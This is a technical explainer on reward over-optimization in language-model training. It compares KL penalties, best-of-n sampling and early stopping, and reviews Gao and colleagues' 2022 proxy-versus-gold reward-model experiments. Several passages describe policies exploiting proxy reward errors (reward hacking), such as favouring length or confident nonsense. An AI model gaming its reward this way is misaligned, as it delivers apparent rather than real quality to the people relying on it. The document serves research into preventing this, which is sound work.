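*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression in the limit of infinitely small steps. Both methods shrink the ordinary least-squares fit, most strongly in directions where the inputs vary least. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, ridge with penalty λ keeps a fraction v/(v+λ) of the fit, and stopping at time t keeps 1 − exp(−tv). The natural calibration is t = 1/λ, the same as β = 1/(ηt) for policies. With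 this calibration, a direction with v equal to λ keeps 50% of its fit under ridge and 63% under early stopping. No conversion between t and λ makes the fractions agree in every direction.

With stopping time t = 1/λ, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs and any t. The proof shows that, in each direction, early stopping leaves less of the true signal unfitted than ridge does and fits at most 1.30 times as much of the noise. Squaring 1.30 gives the 1.69 bound. If both methods use their best settings, and the error is averaged over true coefficients with no preferred direction, early stopping's error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

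In one simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 inputs, the two methods were closer still, with early stopping at worst 1.22 times as bad as ridge under t = 1/λ. When Ali and colleagues instead matched solutions by the length of their coefficient vectors, which is their distance from the starting point, the largest ratio fell to 1.005, though they had no theory to explain the closer match. This gives some support for comparing policies at equal KL divergence instead of equal ηt, at least for methods as similar as these two.

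Each early-stopped solution is also the exact optimum of a penalized regression, but the penalty varies by direction, whereas ridge uses the same λ everywhere. In a direction of variance v, the early-stopping penalty has strength v/(exp(tv) − 1). It nearly matches the ridge penalty in low-variance directions and almost vanishes in high-variance ones.

The equivalence is exact for policies because a fixed reward makes the same contribution to every natural gradient step, so the steps add up. It is only approximate in regression because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves, at different rates in different directions.

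For convex losses in general, the guarantees are looser. Paik and colleagues show that the penalized loss of an early-stopped solution lies between the optimal values at two penalty strengths. For gradient descent, the strengths differ by a factor of 4. For exponentiated gradient descent over d outcomes, the factor is 2d + 2, which is too large to be useful for anything like a language model. A second bound reduces the factor to the order of log d under some conditions, and their experiments suggest that even the first bound is overly cautious. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that, for every smooth convex problem, the gradient descent path and the path of solutions under a squared-length penalty differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

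There is also no agreement on whether early stopping or an explicit penalty is better when they differ. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that for linear regression with a correctly specified model and some conditions on the inputs, the error of early stopping is always at most a constant multiple of ridge's. On some problems, ridge is worse by a factor that grows with the amount of data, even at its best setting. However, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that in a high-dimensional linear model, the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient, while the best early stopping cannot. Both results can hold because the first comparison ignores constant factors.

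These results concern overfitting, where the training data are noisy measurements of the right target. A proxy reward can be systematically wrong, and the factor of 1.69 does not indicate how much true reward is lost in that case.

### Ordinary gradients take another path

Most training uses ordinary gradients, which break the equivalence even for a table of three probabilities. Let the reference policy be (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the rewards (0, 0.5, 1). The policy's parameters are its *logits*, numbers whose exponentials are proportional to the probabilities. The expected reward is 0.4, and the ordinary gradient for each logit is the output's probability multiplied by its advantage over that average:

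π(y) · (r(y) − 0.4)

| Output | Probability | Reward minus average | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

An ordinary gradient step raises the second and third logits equally, because the third output has a much better reward but the policy produces it only a sixth as often as the second. The natural gradient removes the probability factor, so it raises the third logit six times as much as the second.

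After that ordinary step, the second output is still exactly six times as likely as the third. No finite β gives this policy, because every tilt increases the third output's probability relative to the second's. The two methods therefore produce different policies after the first step, whatever the step size.

The difference grows for a while. After seven ordinary gradient steps of size 1, the policy is (0.14, 0.71, 0.15), with an expected proxy reward of 0.50 and a KL divergence of 0.069 nats. The tilted policy with the same expected reward is (0.18, 0.63, 0.18), with a KL divergence of 0.057 nats.

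The ordinary gradient isn't necessarily worse for the true reward, though. It has moved less probability to the rare output with the highest score and more to the common output with a moderate score. If the proxy overrates the rare output, the policy with the larger KL divergence is better. If the proxy scores it correctly, ordinary gradients are just slower to find the best answer.

### Networks, samples and optimizers

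A neural network's outputs share parameters instead of each answer having its own logit, so a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others that the network represents similarly. This can spread good behavior or an exploit across prompts. The path that optimization takes depends on the network's architecture and on what it has already learned, neither of which appears in β = 1/(ηt).

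Designers also can't compute the expected reward over all possible answers, so they estimate each step from samples. An unsampled answer can gain probability only through its resemblance to sampled ones. In the mathematics experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, each update uses 8 sampled answers per prompt. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 43% chance of not appearing among those 8. One with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 100 batches of 64, if the policy stays roughly the same. An exact tilted policy would promote that answer from the start. Stopping early therefore also limits how many answers the optimizer scores, much as a small n does in best-of-n sampling.

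Sampling error in the estimated gradient also pushes the policy in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without adding expected reward. A run with small batches can therefore end up further from the reference policy than a run with large batches and the same proxy reward.

Adaptive optimizers change what the step size means. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so multiplying the reward by ten leaves the updates nearly unchanged, whereas in the exact case it would act like taking ten times as many steps. Gao and colleagues rely on this property when they rescale their reward models only after the experiments, though they note that algorithmic details may cause slight differences. An unpenalized run under Adam therefore shares some of best-of-n's insensitivity to the reward's scale, but 1/(ηt) no longer corresponds to a β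 in units of reward. The scale matters again when the objective includes a KL penalty.

Adam also changes the direction of the steps. In the three-output example, its first step would lower the first logit and raise the other two, all by the same amount, because the division leaves only the sign of each gradient.

PPO's objective implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent version of the policy, not from π_ref. In the exact case, the term (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_t) similarly sets the size of each step, and the number of steps then determines the total distance. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's implicit penalty also indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. They add that it seems to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty does, and that they don't know why. An "unpenalized" PPO run is therefore still regularized, and its number of steps can't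 be compared with that of an optimizer without this implicit penalty.

Because so many settings are involved, a good stopping point for one run is a poor guide to the next. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with a KL penalty, each time with a new starting policy, a new reward model and newly tuned settings. They used the win rate during training, as judged by another language model, to decide when to stop each run. The runs stopped after about 20, 30 and 41 minutes on the same hardware.

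### What "early stopping" can refer to

People use the term for at least two other procedures that don't limit the policy's total distance from the reference.

One form of early stopping is to stop training the reward model early. This helps keep the model from overfitting its comparison data, but a designer can stop at the ideal moment and still over-optimize against the resulting model. Gao and colleagues tested whether the length of this training matters with 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold reward after optimization as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher one. In that range, the amount of comparison data limited the reward model, and training for more or less time on the same comparisons would not have fixed this.

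The other is a cut-off inside PPO. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch of samples, and some implementations end those passes once the policy's KL divergence from the one that generated the batch exceeds a threshold. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the divergence starts again from zero. The cut-off therefore limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but it limits the total distance only if the number of batches is also fixed.

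Even then the limit is weak. Under the quadratic approximation, the square root of the KL divergence adds up across small steps in a consistent direction. If the cut-off limits each update to 0.001 nats, a hundred updates in the same direction can take the policy about 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats from the reference, while a hundred in unrelated directions would take it only about 0.1 nats. Optimization against a fixed proxy reward tends towards the first case, because the same outputs keep getting higher rewards.

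## Converting between n, steps and β

For a fixed reward, varying β produces the same path of policies as varying the number of natural gradient steps t, with β = 1/(ηt), where η is the step size. Best-of-n also follows such a path, but its reward is the logarithm of the original reward's quantile.

### The log-quantile identity

Suppose again that scores vary continuously. Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of an output at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). Because u^(n−1) equals exp((n−1)·log u), the policy is

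π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((n−1)·log u(y))

which is the tilted policy for the reward log u with β = 1/(n−1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write out this identity and conclude that n sets the level of KL regularization. Best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3, or to 30 natural gradient steps of size 0.1 on log u. Best-of-64 corresponds to β = 1/63, or 630 steps. In the other direction, β = 0.2 corresponds to n = 6.

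The identity is informative because log u always increases with the proxy reward and is the same function for every n. Without these properties it would be trivial, since any policy π whose outputs all have positive probability under π_ref solves the KL-penalized problem with reward β·log(π/π_ref).

With discrete outputs, the reward depends slightly on n. Sessa and colleagues derive an exact version that adds a correction for repeated draws, between 0 and (log n)/(n−1). At n = 64 the correction is at most 0.066. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) also assume continuous scores in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, and bound the resulting error in the win rate. For best-of-n, the bound is n times the probability that two reference samples are identical, which is tiny for long answers and large for questions with one dominant answer.

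The logarithm makes best-of-n better at avoiding bad outputs than at finding the best ones. Moving from the median to the top of the ranking raises log u by 0.69, while moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises it by 2.30. Sessa and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the logarithm and the dependence on rank alone make best-of-n harder to exploit than the usual penalized objective.

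Designers can use the identity to train a policy that imitates best-of-n and needs only one sample per answer. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derive a training objective for this in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. A simpler lower bound on it is (n−1)·E_π[log F] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), where F is the probability that a reference sample scores strictly lower. Designers must estimate the quantiles from samples, though, and errors matter more as n grows. At n = 64, mistaking a quantile of 0.99 for 0.98 nearly halves the output's density. In one experiment, Sessa and colleagues estimate quantiles from 16 samples per prompt, which is too few to tell those two values apart.

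Repeating best-of-n changes the conversion. Best-of-n applied to a best-of-n policy is best-of-n² applied to the original, so five rounds of best-of-4 give best-of-1,024, with β = 1/1,023. Five rounds of a KL penalty with β = 1/3, a fixed reward and the reference reset to the latest policy each round would lower the effective β only to 1/15. Best-of-n lowers it further because each round ranks outputs against the improved policy, which multiplies the log-quantile by n.

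### When the raw reward gives the same policy

Designers usually maximize the proxy reward itself under a KL penalty, not its log-quantile. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when scores are continuous, the best-of-n and KL-penalized policies are identical only if r = b + s·log u, where u is the reward's quantile under the reference policy and b and s > 0 are constants. In that case β = s/(n−1), the maximum reward is b, and the gap between b and a reference sample's reward is exponentially distributed with mean s.

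There is no particular reason to expect a reward model's scores to follow that distribution. If the scores are Gaussian, best-of-4 raises the expected proxy reward by 1.03 standard deviations, and the tilted policy with the same KL divergence raises it by 1.13. For best-of-16, the figures are 1.77 and 1.92.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the best-of-n and tilted policies can still converge for the raw reward if responses are very long. They assume that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For responses of m tokens, they set n = exp(mδ), which allows δ nats of KL divergence per token. As m grows, the winning response's token frequencies approach those of the tilted policy, and the KL divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero.

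This result doesn't provide a conversion for practical values of n, because at 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples. The result is also per token, so the total divergence between the policies may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the response length.

At short lengths, the tilted and best-of-n policies differ in structure. Under these assumptions, the tilted policy keeps tokens independent, but best-of-n does not, because it selects whole responses. In a two-token example by Yang and colleagues, each position contains the best token 33.4% of the time under best-of-2. If the positions were independent, both would contain it 11.2% of the time. They actually do so 7.8% of the time, because one good token is often enough for a response to be selected.

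*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the long-response result to models where each token depends on recent context and the reward is a sum of local scores. Such rewards include a repetition penalty, but a learned reward model usually scores a response as a whole.

Yang and colleagues also tried randomly generated reference policies and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies did not exceed 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000, and it stayed below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten outputs. These results suggest the policies are often close well before the theory guarantees it, though random rewards may not resemble a trained reward model's.

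### Similar curves from different policies

Gui and colleagues compare the methods by win rate instead of expected reward. A policy's win rate is the expected quantile of its outputs, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is the tilted policy for the reward u. With multiplier c = 1/β, its win rate and KL divergence are

win rate = [(c−1)·e^c + 1] / [c·(e^c − 1)]

KL = c · (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

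Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats and a win rate of 0.800. At the same divergence, the tilted policy has c of about 4.92 and a win rate of 0.804. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the win rates are 0.667 and 0.676. Gui and colleagues therefore call best-of-n essentially optimal. Their proof assumes that the reward used to rank the samples is the true one. With a learned reward, the proof establishes only that best-of-n is nearly optimal at beating the reference policy on the proxy, not on the true reward.

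The two policies still treat some outputs quite differently:

| Outputs, ranked by proxy reward | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy for u, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.47% |
| Worst half | 50% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Best 10% | 10% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Best 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

The tilted policy returns an output from the bottom 10% 47 times as often as best-of-4 does. It also returns more outputs from the top 1%, where exploits of the proxy would appear. The two effects almost cancel in the win rate.

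Beirami and colleagues illustrate the same point with three outcomes, whose reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. They plot the policies that each method can reach and find that these can be very different, although the curves of win rate against KL are strikingly close. With ties counting half, the outcomes have win rates of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95 against the reference policy. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which do not follow from its own definition.) At the KL divergence of best-of-4, 0.445 nats, the policies are:

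| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0.717 |
| Tilted policy for the win rate | 0.041 | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.724 |

A plot of proxy win rate against KL barely shows how differently best-of-4 and the tilted policy can behave. If the top-ranked outcome is an exploit and only the middle one is good, best-of-4 succeeds 65% of the time and the tilted policy 55%. If only the top-ranked outcome is good, the tilted policy succeeds 41% of the time and best-of-4 34%. If the lowest-ranked outcome is dangerous and the other two are harmless, the tilted policy causes harm five times as often as best-of-4.

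The difference between such policies is limited. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy has no larger KL divergence from π_ref than the tilted policy does, and its expected reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. This bound is 0.02 nats for best-of-4 and the tilted policy for u, and 0.03 nats for the three-outcome example. KL divergence is an average, so even a small value can allow a 47-fold difference in a rare category. The bound also requires one of the two policies to be optimal. Two policies that both fall well short of the optimum can have the same reward and KL divergence but otherwise be very different.

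### The conversion depends on the reward's distribution

Even when designers only want to match KL divergence, they need to know how the proxy reward is distributed under π_ref. The next table converts two values of n into β and a number of natural gradient steps of size 0.1 for four distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution of the proxy reward | β for n = 4 | β for n = 64 | Steps for n = 4 | Steps for n = 64 |
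|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential lower tail, fixed maximum | 0.33 | 0.016 | 30 | 630 |
| Uniform | 0.70 | 0.053 | 14 | 188 |
| Gaussian | 0.89 | 0.40 | 11 | 25 |
| Exponential upper tail, fixed minimum | 1.63 | 1.20 | 6 | 8 |

The policies are identical only in the first row; in the other rows, they match only in KL divergence. Increasing n from 4 to 64 corresponds to dividing β by 21 in the first row but by only 1.4 in the last, so standardizing the reward's variance does not make β comparable across reward models.

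Replacing r with r³ leaves best-of-n unchanged because it preserves the ranking of samples, but it changes the tilted policy, and in general no choice of β can undo that. Amini and colleagues suggest that a rank-based objective may be less sensitive to outliers for this reason. The step counts also change with the reward, and they hold only for exact natural gradients at this step size.

When the reward distribution has a long upper tail, small changes in β can have very large effects. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) states that the tilted policy exists exactly when the expectation of exp(r/β) under π_ref is finite. In the last row of the table, this requires β to be greater than 1. Lowering β from 2 to 1.1 raises the KL divergence from 0.31 to 7.6 nats, and at β = 1 the penalized objective has no maximum. A language model with a finite set of outputs always meets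 the condition, but its KL divergence can rise just as steeply over part of the range. The KL divergence of best-of-n cannot jump in this way because n sets an upper bound on it.

### Different allocations across prompts

When scores are continuous, best-of-n produces the same KL divergence on every prompt, but a fixed β or number of steps produces more on prompts where the proxy reward varies more.

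Tilting a Gaussian proxy reward with standard deviation σ raises its mean by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). If two equally common prompts have such rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, designers who allow an average of 2 nats can reach it with a single β of 1.12. They can also choose a separate β for each prompt so that each gets 2 nats, as it would under best-of-n.

| | KL on prompt 1 (σ = 1) | KL on prompt 2 (σ = 3) | Gain on prompt 1 | Gain on prompt 2 | Average gain |
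|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single β = 1.12 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.89 | 8.05 | 4.47 |
| Equal KL (β = 0.5 and 1.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

The single β gains 12% more proxy reward at any average KL. Both rows use tilted policies, so the difference comes entirely from the allocation. Best-of-n would also lose a little because it isn't the tilted policy for a Gaussian reward.

Whether the extra proxy reward is worth having depends on why the second prompt's scores vary more. If some answers to it really are much better than others, designers should want most of the divergence there. But suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts, and the additional variation on the second is independent Gaussian error in the reward model. Then only a ninth of the second prompt's proxy gain is real. The single β gives an average true gain of 0.89, while equal KL gives 1.33, or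 49% more, because the single β puts 90% of the divergence on the second prompt, where the reward model is less reliable.

A penalty with a single β can also produce equal KL divergence on all prompts with Gaussian rewards, if each prompt's reward is divided by its standard deviation under π_ref. Conversely, varying n between prompts could imitate a single β on unscaled rewards. Both methods need several reference samples per prompt to estimate the spread of the rewards. Best-of-n with a fixed n gives equal KL divergence without this estimate, except on prompts with one dominant answer, where the divergence is lower.

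### Different ranges

Training can move a policy further from its starting point than best-of-n can with a practical number of samples. For example, best-of-n would need about 485 million samples per answer to match the KL divergence of Stiennon and colleagues' furthest PPO policy, which is 19 nats.

Training a policy to imitate best-of-n removes this limit, because designers can use the trained policy as the new reference and repeat the process. With best-of-4, if each round were exact and no output dominated, the divergence from the original reference would exceed 19 nats after 15 rounds, with only four samples per answer in each round. Designers therefore have to limit the number of rounds instead.

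A related advantage of ordinary best-of-n, according to Gui and colleagues, is that it doesn't require estimating the KL divergence. A KL penalty requires estimating it from a finite sample of responses, which is difficult for distributions over long texts. The optimizer may also exploit errors in the estimate, since the estimate is part of the objective.

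## The 2022 experiment that compared all three

The conversions between β, n and steps assume a perfect optimizer and cover only the proxy reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how both rewards change when real language models are optimized by best-of-n sampling, by PPO without a KL penalty, and by PPO with one.

### A reward model in place of people

The experiment copies the setting of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions. The prompts are instructions for many kinds of language task, and the policies are GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The main runs use a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model serves as the gold reward model, and the proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller proxies barely beat chance, so the researchers left them out.)

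Gao and colleagues made the training data by pairing responses to the same prompt and always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for validation, so each proxy in the main runs learned from 90,000. People compare answers less consistently than this. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores, but the results were noisier.

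The experiment shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 is an improvement of half a standard deviation. PPO ran mostly with default settings and had no KL penalty except in one sweep. For best-of-n, n went up to 60,000, and the KL divergence was calculated as log n − (n−1)/n.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the answers that best-of-n picked with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

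| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared by n = 10, but at larger n the proxy gave worse answers higher scores. The gold scores fluctuate because they come from a single question, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model is also fallible, since it scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

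### The fitted curves

Averaged over prompts, the gold reward rises with KL divergence and then falls. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d = √KL, with a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements separately for each method and reward model. A larger β means more over-optimization. This β is not the penalty coefficient from earlier sections, which was zero in the runs that the RL formula describes.

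The square root makes the early part of the curve nearly straight. For example, with a Gaussian proxy reward of standard deviation σ, the tilted policy gains exactly σ·√2·d in proxy reward. The measured proxy scores also grew roughly in proportion to d at high divergences, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them well. The best-of-n proxy curve looks straight, but it bends slightly, so a line fits it poorly.

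The RL formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but extrapolates much worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third constant, and the best-fitting powers were small, which makes them behave almost like a logarithm. The formula describes the data well over a range, but nobody has derived it from a theory of how PPO works.

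Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, because random error in the proxy doesn't explain it. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. To see why random error isn't enough, suppose the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both Gaussian. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold reward by a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the proxy's rise, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy but never falls.

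On this reading, noise lowers α and failures away from the data produce β. In an online forum, a reader of the paper doubted that the two effects separate cleanly. Gao and colleagues replied that some of the noise does separate from the other effect, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

The constants change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies have a smaller β in both formulas. For RL, a single α fits every size, so only β differs between proxies. The researchers could use these trends to predict how much gold reward a proxy of a given size would allow.

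The amount of comparison data also mattered, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. In later experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gain in gold reward followed a + b·√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They fitted this curve for both best-of-n and tilted policies, using ten reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

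Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion and found that the larger policy did not over-optimize more. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence of a general rule.

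### Where the gold reward peaks

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the divergence at which designers should stop. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β)

(One caption in the paper calls α/2β the maximum score, but it is the position of the peak.) For RL, the derivative is α − β·log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β·exp(α/β − 1)

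The exponential makes the RL peak sensitive to small changes in the fitted constants, so it is hard to predict from them. For example, using invented values with α = 1, lowering β from 0.35 to 0.30 moves the peak from 41 nats to 106. The same proportional change in β moves the best-of-n peak by only 36%.

If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for RL. The constants cancel, so we don't need to know them to calculate what fraction of the peak reward is lost by overshooting.

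| KL relative to its value at the peak | Gold reward kept, best-of-n | Gold reward kept, RL |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

A designer sets n or the number of PPO steps and controls the KL divergence only indirectly, so best-of-n may be less dangerous in practice than it looks in this table. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. A designer who trains for twice the best number of steps therefore reaches about four times the KL divergence and loses 39% of the gain.

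Doubling n has a much smaller effect. If the gold reward peaks at 6 nats, or n of about 1,100, doubling n from there loses only 0.3% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 72 billion samples per answer. Too large an n does more harm when the proxy is poor and the gold reward peaks early. With a peak at 1 nat, the best n is about 6, and an n of about 150 loses the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues also use the RL formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose designers split a run of total distance d into k equal parts and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each part contributes (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), and the total is

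d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

At the distance where a single run would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gold reward of one round. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail when the number of rounds is large. Offline training always has only one round, so it would not get this gain.

### How well the fits predict

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit their data, so a good fit to that data is weak evidence for the formulas. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because they also tested it on new data. They chose it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the new gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

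This was a real prediction, but it extrapolated less far than the sample counts suggest. Sixty times as many samples gave 1.7 times the KL divergence and only 1.3 times the distance d, the variable in the formula. For RL, the researchers fitted the constants to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest. This check is weaker because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula.

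### Best-of-n against PPO

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas PPO moves further away with each step.

An idealized optimizer would follow the tilted policies, so it would do at least as well on the proxy as best-of-n at every KL divergence. PPO did much worse than best-of-n, so it was far from this ideal, and much of its divergence must have come from changes that did little for the proxy reward. The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence gives an upper bound, so a more exact value could only widen the gap between the two methods.

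A KL limit tuned for best-of-n would therefore stop PPO too early, and one tuned for PPO would let best-of-n run well past its peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence measures the amount of optimization within one method and should not be used to compare methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence but no reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

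The methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, which makes sense because both optimize the proxy reward. At first PPO still needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. It later peaks at a higher gold reward, so PPO would do better in this experiment if designers could stop each method at its best point.

### Adding a KL penalty

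In the remaining sweep, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty coefficients. Runs with larger penalties levelled off at lower KL divergences, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence as a penalized one would therefore have given the same gold reward. The researchers describe the penalty's effect on the gold reward as equivalent to early stopping.

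At a given KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs but no higher gold reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, the researchers left it out of all their other RL runs.

The exact theory can't explain this result, because exact natural gradient steps would make the proxy curves coincide as well. The penalty must have let PPO gain more reward for the same divergence, but only as measured by the proxy.

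A forum reader pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized runs must therefore have learned different policies that the gold model scored equally. This follows if the gap in proxy reward is not noise, because a policy has only one expected proxy reward. The reader added that the overlap should disappear as proxies improve. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence would also mean a higher gold reward.

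Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation. One of them guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that "those extra steps do something weird". If so, the policy may exploit the proxy further during those steps, and the difference could disappear once reward models are good enough.

Which runs look better also depends on what the designer holds fixed. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 20 nats, and a penalized run reaches a certain proxy reward at 10 nats while an unpenalized run reaches it at 15. At that proxy reward, the penalized policy has the lower gold reward because it is further from the peak. If the runs instead reach a higher proxy reward at 25 and 35 nats, both are past the peak and the penalized policy has the higher gold reward.

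### Is the penalty redundant?

Replacing the penalty with early stopping may not be safe for every kind of reward. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2022 result when they write that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. They add that some recent work on rule-based rewards, such as checks of a final mathematical answer, has dropped it. But they warn that dropping it with learned reward models or language-model judges risks reward hacking, their term for exploiting a proxy's errors.

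The overlap of the gold curves is less certain than the paper's other results. The sweep covers only one policy size and one proxy size. In the discussion under the forum post by leogao, the paper's first author, a reader asked whether the researchers had quantified the equivalence. The reply was that they were "just observing" that the curves overlap. The reader also asked for the KL divergence between a penalized policy and an early-stopped one, but the reply was that the data were not readily available. The paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). In the forum, Gao and colleagues said that they had some evidence of other settings where the curves did not overlap, though they had also seen the overlap in other environments. Later experiments have also produced contrary results.

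Even a perfect overlap would show only that the gold model rates the policies equally. The 2023 version of the paper adds that this kind of simulation gives only a lower bound on over-optimization, and that Gao and colleagues expect the underestimate to worsen as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The proxy in the penalty sweep has a fifth of the gold model's parameters, so it is towards the large end of the range of proxy sizes.

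The proxy and gold reward models may also share mistakes because they are similar. If a policy learns to produce confident nonsense that both models score highly, it counts as an improvement in the experiment. The penalized policies changed in a way that raised the proxy reward and left the gold reward unchanged, and people might have judged that change better or worse than the gold model's score suggests. The simulation also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which leogao thinks plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal.

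Even the runs without a KL penalty were regularized, because PPO limits each update by clipping. When an output's probability has changed by more than a set fraction since the last batch, the objective gives no reward for moving it further in the same direction. Gao and colleagues set that fraction at 0.2. They therefore compared PPO's own limit with the same limit plus a KL penalty, and an optimizer without any such limit might have needed the penalty more.

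Clipping doesn't reliably replace the penalty, though. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes PPO runs that replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. In these runs, a 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting and eventually over-optimized even with a clipping range of 0.0001, two thousand times tighter than in the 2022 experiment. The bonus may itself have pushed the model away from the reference policy, so the runs don't directly test the effect of removing the penalty alone.

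Early stopping can replace the penalty only if designers know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the best stopping point afterwards because they had gold scores for the whole run. Without those scores, a designer can easily miss it. According to the fitted formula, an unpenalized run that lasts twice as long as it should loses more than a third of its gain. A well-chosen penalty would hold the policy near the KL divergence of the best stopping point.

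## Later experiments in language models and control tasks

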